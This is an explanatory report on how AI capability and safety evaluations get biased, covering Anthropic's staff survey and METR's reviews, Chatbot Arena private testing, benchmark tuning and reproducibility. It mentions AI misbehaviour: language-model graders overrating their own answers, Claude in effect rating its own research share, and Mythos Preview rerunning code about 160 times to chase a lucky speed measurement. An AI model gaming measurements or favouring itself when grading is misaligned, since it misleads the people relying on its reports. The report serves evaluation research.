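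Of the 16 respondents, eleven thought a replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of these last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this. Some doubted, for example, that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five, and the system card gives the result as 0 of 16. Anthropic reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

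METR examined the survey as part of an outside review of the risk report, and Anthropic gave it the list of questions and some details of the follow-up. METR published two versions of its review in May 2026, one on the risk report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In the original version, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, since one of the five people had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but the person's view on the threshold is still unknown. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a conversation, and one did not answer.

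The wording of the options is a bigger problem. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance of such a capability within three months at 40%, which is far from very low, they would all have chosen that option, and Anthropic could have reported exactly the same result.

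METR also thought the survey's presentation might have nudged people towards low answers. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter level of safeguards at stake, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so an employee who did expect them had to contradict the heading. METR did not object to telling staff the survey's purpose, and it reported no measurement of how much the wording changed the answers.

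The risk report also slightly overstated what staff had ruled out. Anthropic had asked them about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but the report omitted that word. The low-level coding test suggests the omission could matter, since Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffolding, less than half the speed-up it achieved with an experimental version.

METR rated each issue by its effect on the risk report's conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably change it.

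| Problem | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge AI's effect on their work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no (original version only) | Significant |
| Anthropic gives no explicit argument that AI research is an early warning for other dangerous fields | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
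| Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The title and wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |
| The risk report omits the word "modest" (original version only) | Minor |

Two of the significant issues would remain even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably reasonable but wanted an argument for it. METR also noted that AI could run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Progress could then become dangerously fast even though the junior researcher's job was not fully automated.

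METR rated none of the issues critical, which makes the survey look better than it was. METR agreed that the risk was very low, and that conclusion appears to have been right, but the survey did not establish it. METR also relied substantially on its own test results for Opus 4.6 and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of science. METR said that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would probably have rated some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model in February.

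### Checking only the yes answers

Anthropic had a sensible reason to question people whose answers seemed inconsistent, but it questioned everyone who had said yes and, as far as its account shows, nobody who had said no. People who misread a question can wrongly answer either yes or no, so following up only on the yes answers can lower their number but never raise it.

Suppose that 4 of 16 employees believe a model has reached the threshold and 12 do not, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. One of the four believers says no and three of the twelve sceptics say yes, so the company records six yes answers, three of them mistaken. If it contacts only those six people, it corrects the three mistaken answers and reports three yes answers. If it contacts everyone, it also finds the believer who said no by mistake and reports four.

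More generally, let *N* be the number of employees, *k* the number who believe the model has reached the threshold, and *m* the share of each group that misreads the question.

| Method | Yes answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| No follow-up | *k*(1 − *m*) + (*N* − *k*)*m* | 6 |
| Follow-up of yes answers only | *k*(1 − *m*) | 3 |
| Follow-up of everyone | *k* | 4 |

In this example, the one-sided check brings the count closer to the truth, from two too many to one too few. It is still a poor method for a rule-out claim, because it undercounts the believers whenever there are both believers and misreadings. A company trying to show that a model is not dangerous should be most careful about errors that make the model look safe.

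The calculation is somewhat reassuring about Opus 4.6. If none of the 16 employees believed the model would meet the threshold, then five of them (31%) got the question wrong or answered too hastily the first time. If believers made mistakes at the same rate, one believer would have about a 31% chance of being among the eleven who said "unlikely", and two believers would both be there only about 10% of the time. Misreading alone is therefore unlikely to have hidden several believers among the eleven.

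That reassurance depends on the five changing their answers freely. METR warned that employees may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure here, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The other eleven were not invited to reconsider. Some of them might have become more worried on reflection, just as some of the five became less worried.

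Anthropic did not repeat the follow-up for its next survey. In April 2026, 18 employees answered questions about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it would have one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would have lowered these numbers, but left them unchanged. The original numbers are more useful to readers than a corrected count because they keep the disagreement visible.

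Anthropic described the results as consistent with Mythos Preview not being a drop-in replacement. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos The System Card*, objected that this was the wrong test, because the results also seemed consistent with the model being one. The objection is a good one, because a survey result helps to rule out a capability only to the extent that the result would be surprising if the model had it. If the model were a drop-in replacement, one firm yes and four at even odds would not be very surprising from colleagues who had just begun to work with it.

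This time Anthropic relied mainly on its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, to judge how the model performed in daily work, with the survey as secondary evidence. It admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to make clear to outsiders. It also investigated early staff claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different in kind than first thought. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only the positive claims introduced some selection bias. It did not describe searching for contributions that staff had overlooked.

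### How well people judge AI's effect on their work

METR doubted the answers partly because of its own experiments. In a 2025 trial, it randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them faster, but measurements showed that it had slowed them down. The trial used models from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. But the trial still shows that skilled people can misjudge even the direction of an effect on their own work.

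In contrast to the earlier study, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February says newer data suggest a material speed-up from more recent models. METR also concluded that its method had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to help and did not want to work without it. The study therefore lost many of the cases in which AI helped most, and the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest. Many developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. If a developer supervises three agents at once and finishes three tasks in two hours, each task takes two hours by the clock, but the developer has worked two hours in total rather than six.

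In a survey meant to rule out a capability, overestimating AI's help is less worrying than underestimating it, because it makes the model look stronger and so should lead to more caution. But Anthropic's main question was harder than the one about speed, because staff had to predict what the model could do after three months of improvements that nobody had yet made. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge this upper limit for a model they had not used for long. Someone may know exactly how Opus 4.6 fails today without knowing which of those failures a better tool would fix.

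The productivity estimates in the surveys are also hard to interpret. For Opus 4.6, they ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Opus 4.5, the older model, had the same median but a higher mean of 220%, probably because Anthropic had surveyed mostly heavy users of Opus 4.5 and a broader group for Opus 4.6. Because the sample changed along with the model, readers cannot use the surveys to compare the two models.

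For Mythos Preview, staff reported a geometric mean gain of about fourfold over working without AI. That is above the threefold limit in Anthropic's 2025 rule, though the rule used the median. By then Anthropic had redefined the threshold to require that a model either replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace. Anthropic argued that a fourfold gain on individual tasks would less than double the pace of overall progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a gain roughly ten times larger. The point about computing power is sound, but the estimate relies on self-reported gains and a judgement about how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and either could be very wrong.

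From February to April 2026, METR ran a much larger survey than Anthropic's, asking 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers how they use AI tools at work. If a random sample splits evenly on a question, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points for 16 people and about 2.7 for 349. If five of 16 people answer yes, the result is compatible with anything from about 11% to 59% of all staff agreeing. But if most people overestimate how much AI helps them, a larger sample will reduce the sampling error without correcting that bias. Evidence that doesn't depend on what people say can therefore help, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists observational data and economic modelling alongside the survey.

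### What staff can tell a developer

Employees are probably most reliable when they describe particular failures. In the Opus 4.6 survey, they said the model struggled to change a plan after learning something new, lost track of large codebases and missed simple solutions. Two months later, staff who tried Mythos Preview reported some of the same weaknesses, including poor "taste" and trouble managing ambiguous, week-long tasks. A developer can turn such complaints into tests to measure how often the problems occur.

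Records of the work are better still, because other people can examine them. Anthropic published several examples for Mythos Preview. In one, a user asked the model twice to check the facts in a tutorial it had written and still found errors afterwards. In another, after making a program faster, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated the same code to try to get a lucky measurement. These are convincing examples of poor research judgement. But Anthropic found them by searching internal reports of problems, so they don't show how often the model works well, or whether its successes would be enough to replace a junior researcher.

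A detailed report of success can be important even if it comes from one person. Several employees in the Opus 4.6 survey thought the model had enough "raw power" for a junior researcher's work and sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day with some human guidance. If a colleague can confirm such a case from the records, it outweighs the opinions of several others who have never seen the model do the same. Staff surveys, like capability tests, are therefore better for warning that a model may have a capability than for ruling one out.

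METR recommended that Anthropic add an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people give any percentage. Percentages also show disagreements that a count would hide, though an average can hide them too. If 14 people answer 2% and two answer 60%, the average is about 9%, the same as if everybody had answered 9%, but the two high answers are a reason to find out what those people have seen. METR also wanted more participants, neutral wording, and a description of what access people had to the model and for how long.

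The follow-up also needs to change. A company could have someone with no part in the release decision question every respondent or a random sample of them. It could publish the original answers next to the revised ones and report missing answers as missing. It should also ask separately about full automation and faster progress, since faster progress could become dangerous without full automation.

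Even with these changes, opinions may lag behind what a model can do. METR suggested that Anthropic also track earlier signs of faster progress, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on different inputs to AI research. Staff forecasts would be more useful if the company checked them later. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a single forecast it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If no replacement appears within three months, a person who said 40% scores 0.16 and one who said 5% scores 0.0025. Over many forecasts, the scores would help the company see whose judgement to trust. But Anthropic asked what the model could become with better scaffolding, so the company could score the answers fairly only if somebody spent those three months trying to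 build that scaffolding.

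## How bias enters without dishonesty

Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey could bias the count even if nobody intended it to. Developers make many similar choices when they test a model, such as which version to test, when to stop and who marks the answers. Each choice may be sensible and every published number accurate, but the result will be biased if the choices consistently favour one outcome.

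### Choosing the best of several versions

A developer often finishes training with several candidate versions of a model and picks one partly by its test scores. Suppose there are ten versions, each of which would answer 70% of a very large pool of questions correctly, and the developer tests them on 500 questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205

or about 2 percentage points. Some versions will score above 70% by luck, and the developer will pick the luckiest. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The winner therefore scores about 73%, although it is no better than the other nine. A single version has about an 8% chance of scoring 73% or more, but the chance that at least one of ten will do so is about 55%.

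| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess on this test, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 |

The excess is smaller if the versions' sampling errors are correlated, for instance because all the versions answer the same unusually easy questions. If half the variance in their scores is shared, the excess for ten versions falls to about 2.2 points. In practice the versions will also differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead will be real. If their true abilities vary as much as the sampling errors do, the winner scores about 4.5 points above the average version, and about half of that lead reflects greater ability.

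Trying ten prompts on one model and reporting the best score inflates the result in the same way. A developer can avoid this by using one set of questions to choose the version or prompt and another to measure the score it reports.

Removing faulty questions can also bias a score. Suppose 30 of the 500 questions are faulty, but the faults don't affect how often the model gets them right. A model that scores 70% will fail about 9 of the 30. If the team looks for faults only among the failures, it removes those 9 and the score rises to 71.3%. If it reviews every question, it removes all 30 and the score stays at 70%.

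### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about selection among versions concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor submits a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends on the gap between their scores *R*:

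*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with an 11-point lead should win about 51.6% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million Chatbot Arena votes and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a few developers had tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. In a sample of about 5,800 votes collected between January and March 2025, it identified 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard for vision models. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories.

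To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model to the leaderboard. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The paper also describes a simulation, but its reported results conflict. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and had nothing to do with the real site. This objection is sound, because the gain in such a simulation is the assumed spread multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of versions, about 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The two reported gains imply spreads of about 65 and 27 points, so they cannot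 rest on the same assumptions.

Arena estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also correctly pointed out that the gap between the identical copies was within the statistical noise, but a developer who picks the higher score benefits from that noise. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if the margins are 95% intervals. With errors of that size, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. The advantage is therefore probably real, though far below 100 points, and it can move a model several places where scores on the leaderboard are close together.

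The two sides also disagreed about fairness. According to Arena, its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any provider could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and Cohere had tested two to three times as many versions as xAI or OpenAI that year. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after one of their models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, with an abstract that still described the private testing as undisclosed.

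In May 2025, LMArena (later renamed Arena) changed some of its rules. If a developer had privately tested more than ten versions at once, the site began to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and release all the votes behind the leaderboard. By April 2026, it marked the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model had enough new votes, however many versions the developer had tried.

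If the site combines new votes with the old ones, the excess shrinks only gradually. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, three-fifths of the excess would remain. Developers can still test many versions and withdraw them without publishing the scores. Singh and colleagues had recommended that the site publish every score and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

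### Stopping when the model passes

A developer can also get a favourable result by choosing when to stop a test. The model with a true score of 70% has about an 8% chance of scoring 73% or more on all 500 questions. If the team checks after the first 100 questions and stops if the score is at least 73%, the chance of a pass is already nearly 30%, because scores vary more in small samples. Each further check increases the chance of a pass.

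A team may stop testing once it gets a favorable result without thinking of it as stopping early. When a model fails a safety test, engineers look for a bug, fix something and run the test again, moving on once it passes. If a model has a 20% chance of passing by luck on each attempt and the fixes make no difference, five attempts give it a 67% chance of passing at least once.

Arena prevents early stopping for public models because nobody can pause or end a test once it has begun. But a developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time, and can submit one version after another until one gets a score the developer likes.

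### Rivals' settings and missing tests

Developers know which prompts and tools suit their own model and usually spend less effort on a rival's. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) gives an example from the release of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that the model scored 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, when prompted to reason step by step. The rivals' scores came from tests without that prompt. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4.

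Anthropic had earlier compared Claude 3 Opus with the scores OpenAI published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023, although OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo did better than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan found scores for both. The choice of scores may have been innocent, because companies often update models without publishing new results, leaving rivals with only old ones to cite. Chan also thought Anthropic was right to consider Opus slightly better overall, so the comparison was weak but its conclusion was probably correct.

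Leaving out tests can have as large an effect. Two equally good models would each win about five of ten benchmarks. If a developer reports only the six on which its model did best, the model appears to win five of six. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o covered six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four, but the omission alone cannot show that. Developers may drop a benchmark because it is too easy or has too many errors. Readers could judge such omissions if developers listed every test they ran and explained why they left any out.

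### Tuning to a familiar test

A developer that uses the same test for months will naturally fix the weaknesses the test reveals. The score then rises because the model has improved at the test, but the improvement may not carry over to other work. New questions of the same kind cannot correct for this, because the model has improved at those too.

Llama 4 is the clearest case, though Meta tuned the model deliberately. The Decoder reports that, after users complained, Meta acknowledged deploying a chatbot optimised for Chatbot Arena. The Maverick model performed significantly worse when Meta submitted it without that optimisation.

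To test how much such tuning could achieve, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts marked by an AI model, so the experiment does not measure votes on the real site. The paper reports a 98.6% correlation between the two, but this does not fully answer the objection, because two tests that rank ordinary models alike can still disagree about a model trained for one of them.

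### Models that grade their own answers

Many tests ask for written answers, which are slow for people to mark, so developers often use a language model as the grader. Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own answers higher than equally good answers from other models. A higher average score for the grader's own answers is not enough to show self-preference, because those answers may be better.

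Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two explanations by using human ratings as the measure of quality. Leaving out an adjustment for which aspect of the answer the grader was marking, their statistical model is

*J* = *a* + *bH* + *gS* + *fF* + error

Here *J* is the grader's score and *H* is the human score for the same answer. *S* is 1 if the grader wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and *F* is 1 if another model from the same family wrote it. The terms *a* and *b* account for a grader that is generally lenient or uses the scale differently from people. The term *g* is the extra credit the grader gives its own answers, and *f* is the extra credit it gives answers from other models in its family.

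Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded all 5,364 answers. Three trained people also rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of models in the same family, whereas Llama 3 8B underrated its own. These biases were small, but they could change a ranking because most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. A difference of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the measured bias.

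The method assumes that the human ratings are unbiased, and even random errors in them can distort the result. Suppose a model's answers are 0.10 better than its rivals' and it grades all answers fairly. If noise in the human ratings halves the estimate of *b*, the analysis attributes only 0.05 of the difference to quality and counts the other 0.05 as self-preference. The human raters all agreed 81% of the time, but much of that agreement arose because nearly all the ratings were high. After correcting for chance, their agreement was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with ratings from models in other families, so human error is a less likely explanation.

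*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided human ratings by using requirements that a program can check, such as an instruction to use no commas. Models still favoured their own answers when grading. On a set of coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed requirement as met in its own answers as in those of unrelated models. Yet 97% of its verdicts were correct, so a developer that checked only the grader's overall accuracy would have missed the bias.

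On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of five models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear self-preference there, so a developer has to measure the bias for each grader and test. Pombal and colleagues found that combining graders from several families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

### Claude's share of research at Anthropic

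Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect judging its own contribution.

Treat each piece of work as led either by Claude or by a person. If Claude's true share is *p*, the grader recognises a fraction *s* of the work that Claude led, and it wrongly credits Claude with a fraction *e* of the rest, the reported share is

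*r* = *sp* + *e*(1 − *p*)

The February figure is somewhat reassuring. The reported share was below 1%, so *e*, the rate at which the grader wrongly credited Claude with people's work, must have been below about 1% then. If *e* was the same in August, wrong credits would account for less than one of the 26 points.

But the grader's error rate may have changed. In February it was probably clear who led most of the work, but by August people and Claude may have shared far more of it. If the grader wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the work that people led, and recognised everything Claude led, the true share in August would be about 18%. A newer grader could also have judged the same work differently. The rise is too large for a small, constant bias to explain, but the 26% figure is much less certain.

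Research on self-preference does not show how large the error is, because it measures how models rate the quality of an answer, not how they judge who led a project. People from outside the project or a model from another developer could rate a random sample of the same work. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who will monitor such measures, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

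### Incentives in both directions

It is not obvious whether Anthropic would prefer this estimate to be high or low. A high share makes Claude look like a capable researcher and supports the company's case that the public needs to know more about the pace of AI development. But it also suggests that the company may be close to a capability threshold for automated research.

Developers often face this conflict because high capability scores attract customers and investors, while low danger scores help them avoid delays and expensive safeguards. The same ability can count towards both scores, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software is useful to programmers and to criminals. Each bias described above can therefore lower scores as well as raise them. If a developer tests ten equally good versions for a dangerous ability and reports the lowest score, that score will be about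 3 points too low on average.

Even a cautious statistical method can favour the developer. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five steps in making a biological weapon, and reported no statistically significant effect. It had applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when researchers test several hypotheses, since each test is another chance of a false positive. Chan argues that the five steps were parts of a single task, and that adding them together showed a significant benefit for experts. The same kind of correction that protects readers from exaggerated claims in an advertisement makes a real danger easier to miss in a danger test.

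Forecasts leave even more room for judgement. Anthropic considered its staff's roughly fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview far too small to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a gain of about fivefold would be enough, if the gain means that people work that much faster. By that guess, the reported gain was already close to enough. Both estimates are rough, but the developer's made its model look further from the threshold.

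In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the later models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Errors that an outside evaluator shares

An outside evaluator can correct some of these biases fairly easily, even if it depends on the developer for money. It has no product of its own to promote, so it has less reason to give rivals weak settings or leave out tests that the rivals won. If it uses new questions, a version that the developer picked because of a lucky score will on average score at its true level.

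External evaluation can't correct for choices that the developer made before handing over the model. In Chatbot Arena, an external evaluation, the public judges the answers, but selection still affected the results because developers chose which versions to release. An outsider who runs a familiar public benchmark will also get the same inflated score from a model that its developer tuned to that benchmark. If the outsider uses the developer's own model to mark the answers, the scores will also include any bias that model has toward its own answers.

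Reviewers who rely on a developer's account can miss what it omits. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their assessment, which they called relatively lightweight, solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can find gaps and bad arguments, but it has little chance of finding a failed test that the developer left out.

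Evaluators may also share errors through the AI tools they work with. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour on a judgement call, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Two otherwise unconnected teams could therefore make the same questionable choice because they used the same agent.

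Agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence when they share a source of error. If four evaluators each have an independent error of about 2 points, averaging their results reduces the error to about 1 point. If all four use a grader that adds 3 points, the average is also 3 points too high, and their agreement makes the mistake harder to notice. An evaluator with a different grader and new questions would be more useful than a fifth one with the same setup.

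## Whether a result can be reproduced

Two teams can test the same model properly and still get different scores. Separating three kinds of repetition helps to find out why, because each can fail for a different reason.

A team can run its own test again. If the score changes a lot, random variation is too large for fine comparisons, and the team needs more attempts. Another team can run the test with the original code, questions and settings. If it gets a different score, one of the teams has made a mistake or something they did not record has changed, such as the model version. Another team can also build its own setup from a description of the method. A different score then suggests that the result depends on choices the description left open, so the claim has to be narrower.

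Researchers disagree about what to call these checks. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, use "replicability" when another team follows the original setup and "reproducibility" only when it changes the method or data. They acknowledge that others use the words differently. A reader who learns that a result "was reproduced" therefore still has to find out what the second team did.

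### Running the same test again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), national AI institutes gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks from the Intercode benchmark. One model had mixed results on 45 of the tasks and the other on 39.

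If the model's chance of success on task *i* is *pᵢ*, and the team makes *k* attempts at each of *n* tasks, the standard error of the average score from one run to the next is

√( Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / (*n*²*k*) )

Tasks that the model always solves or always fails add no variance between runs. If the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 of the 79 tasks and always gets the same result on the others, the standard error with one attempt per task is √(40 × 0.25)/79, or about 4 percentage points. Five attempts reduce it to 1.8 points and ten to 1.3. Seah and colleagues likewise found that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Extra attempts do not reduce the sampling error from using a limited set of questions.

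### What moves a score while the model stays the same

Other differences remain no matter how many attempts a team makes. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tests public models, describes how scores depend on the harness and on how testers access the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how the computers running a test affect its results. The table combines figures from both with some from the institutes' exercise. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real projects, Terminal-Bench has tasks that a model does through the command line, and GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions.

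| What changed | Test | Effect on the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking | Epoch AI |
| Interface to the model | tau-bench | 23 points, by the developer MiniMax's account | Epoch AI |
| Limits on memory and processors | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points | Anthropic |
| Five times the memory | SWE-bench | 1.54 points | Anthropic |
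| Prompt | Intercode | Drops of about 1 to 6 points | Seah and colleagues |
| Token budget doubled to 5 million | Cybench, one model | Negligible | Seah and colleagues |
| Prompt and randomness setting | GPQA Diamond | Range of 74% to 80%, not statistically significant | Epoch AI |

The harness has a large effect on tests of agents because it determines which tools they can use, but the effect of memory is less obvious. Anthropic first enforced the memory limits listed for each task by killing any program that exceeded them, even briefly, and 5.8% of attempts crashed. Tripling the limits cut crashes to 2.1% without clearly changing the score, since most of those attempts would have failed anyway. When Anthropic removed the limits, crashes fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The test had become easier because the model could now install large software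 packages and run heavier programs. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on leaderboards for agent tests unless the setups are documented and matched.

In the institutes' exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia started from a common setup and changed one setting at a time. Most changes had little effect. A higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, worsened one model's performance but not the other's, probably because the second model's settings already excluded unlikely words. Removing a tool had no significant effect overall, but the test was mild because models that lost the Python tool could still run Python from the command line.

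These small effects may not hold for other models. One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, and doubling its token budget barely helped because the model kept repeating itself. A larger budget did help in UK AISI's later hacking exercises, so an evaluator has to measure the budget's effect again for each new model.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

Several of these differences occurred together in a dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved 25% of them. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch AI's own results, released on April 18, 2025, were lower. Dataconomy put the new score at around 10%.

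OpenAI had obtained the higher figure by letting the model use a great deal of computing power. It had also published a lower-bound score, which matched what Epoch AI found. The tests also used different sets of problems; BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI's comparison of a version with 180 problems and a later one with 290. The public version of o3 was also a different model, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before release. The foundation said the public version was tuned for chat and products, and that all the released versions used less computing power than the one it had tested.

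If the 290 problems include the original 180, the change in problems cannot explain the whole gap. A model that solves 25% of 180 problems solves 45, which is 15.5% of 290 even if it fails every new one. The rest of the gap must come mainly from the model, its computing power and the harness, but the published figures do not show how much each contributed. Epoch AI's result is good evidence that users of the public model should not have expected 25%, but weak evidence that OpenAI misreported its own test, because Epoch AI did not repeat that test.

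Both scores are now only of historical interest. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) reports that the benchmark had 300 problems in three tiers as of June 2026, so anyone comparing a recent score with o3's needs to check which problems each score covers.

### Changing setups for SWE-bench Verified

Developers have also changed their own tests between releases. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a post on LessWrong from May 2026, describes how three companies ran SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's reasoning. It turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 trials, then went back to five trials for Mythos and Opus 4.7. OpenAI used 477 tasks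 from o3-mini onwards. Google apparently used the whole set for Gemini 3 and averaged ten trials.

Averaging 25 trials instead of five makes a score less noisy but does not raise or lower it. Tools and reasoning can change what the model can do, and leaving out tasks can move the score in either direction. If a model solves 382 of 477 tasks, or 80.1%, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 76.4% to 81.0%, depending on how it does on the missing 23. Leaving them out probably changes the score by much less than this range allows, unless they are unusually hard or easy, but companies often compete over leads of two or three points.

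The post gives an innocent explanation for many of the changes. In the rush before a release, a company may plan ten trials, lose three to technical faults and report five. Outside testers face similar problems. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs the 484 tasks that work on its own computers, and it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. Model scores from before and after the upgrade may not be comparable, even though Epoch AI measured both.

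### Joint tests by national institutes

Government institutes have run the same tests separately and compared the results, which makes it easier to find out why they differ. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes an early example, in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B.

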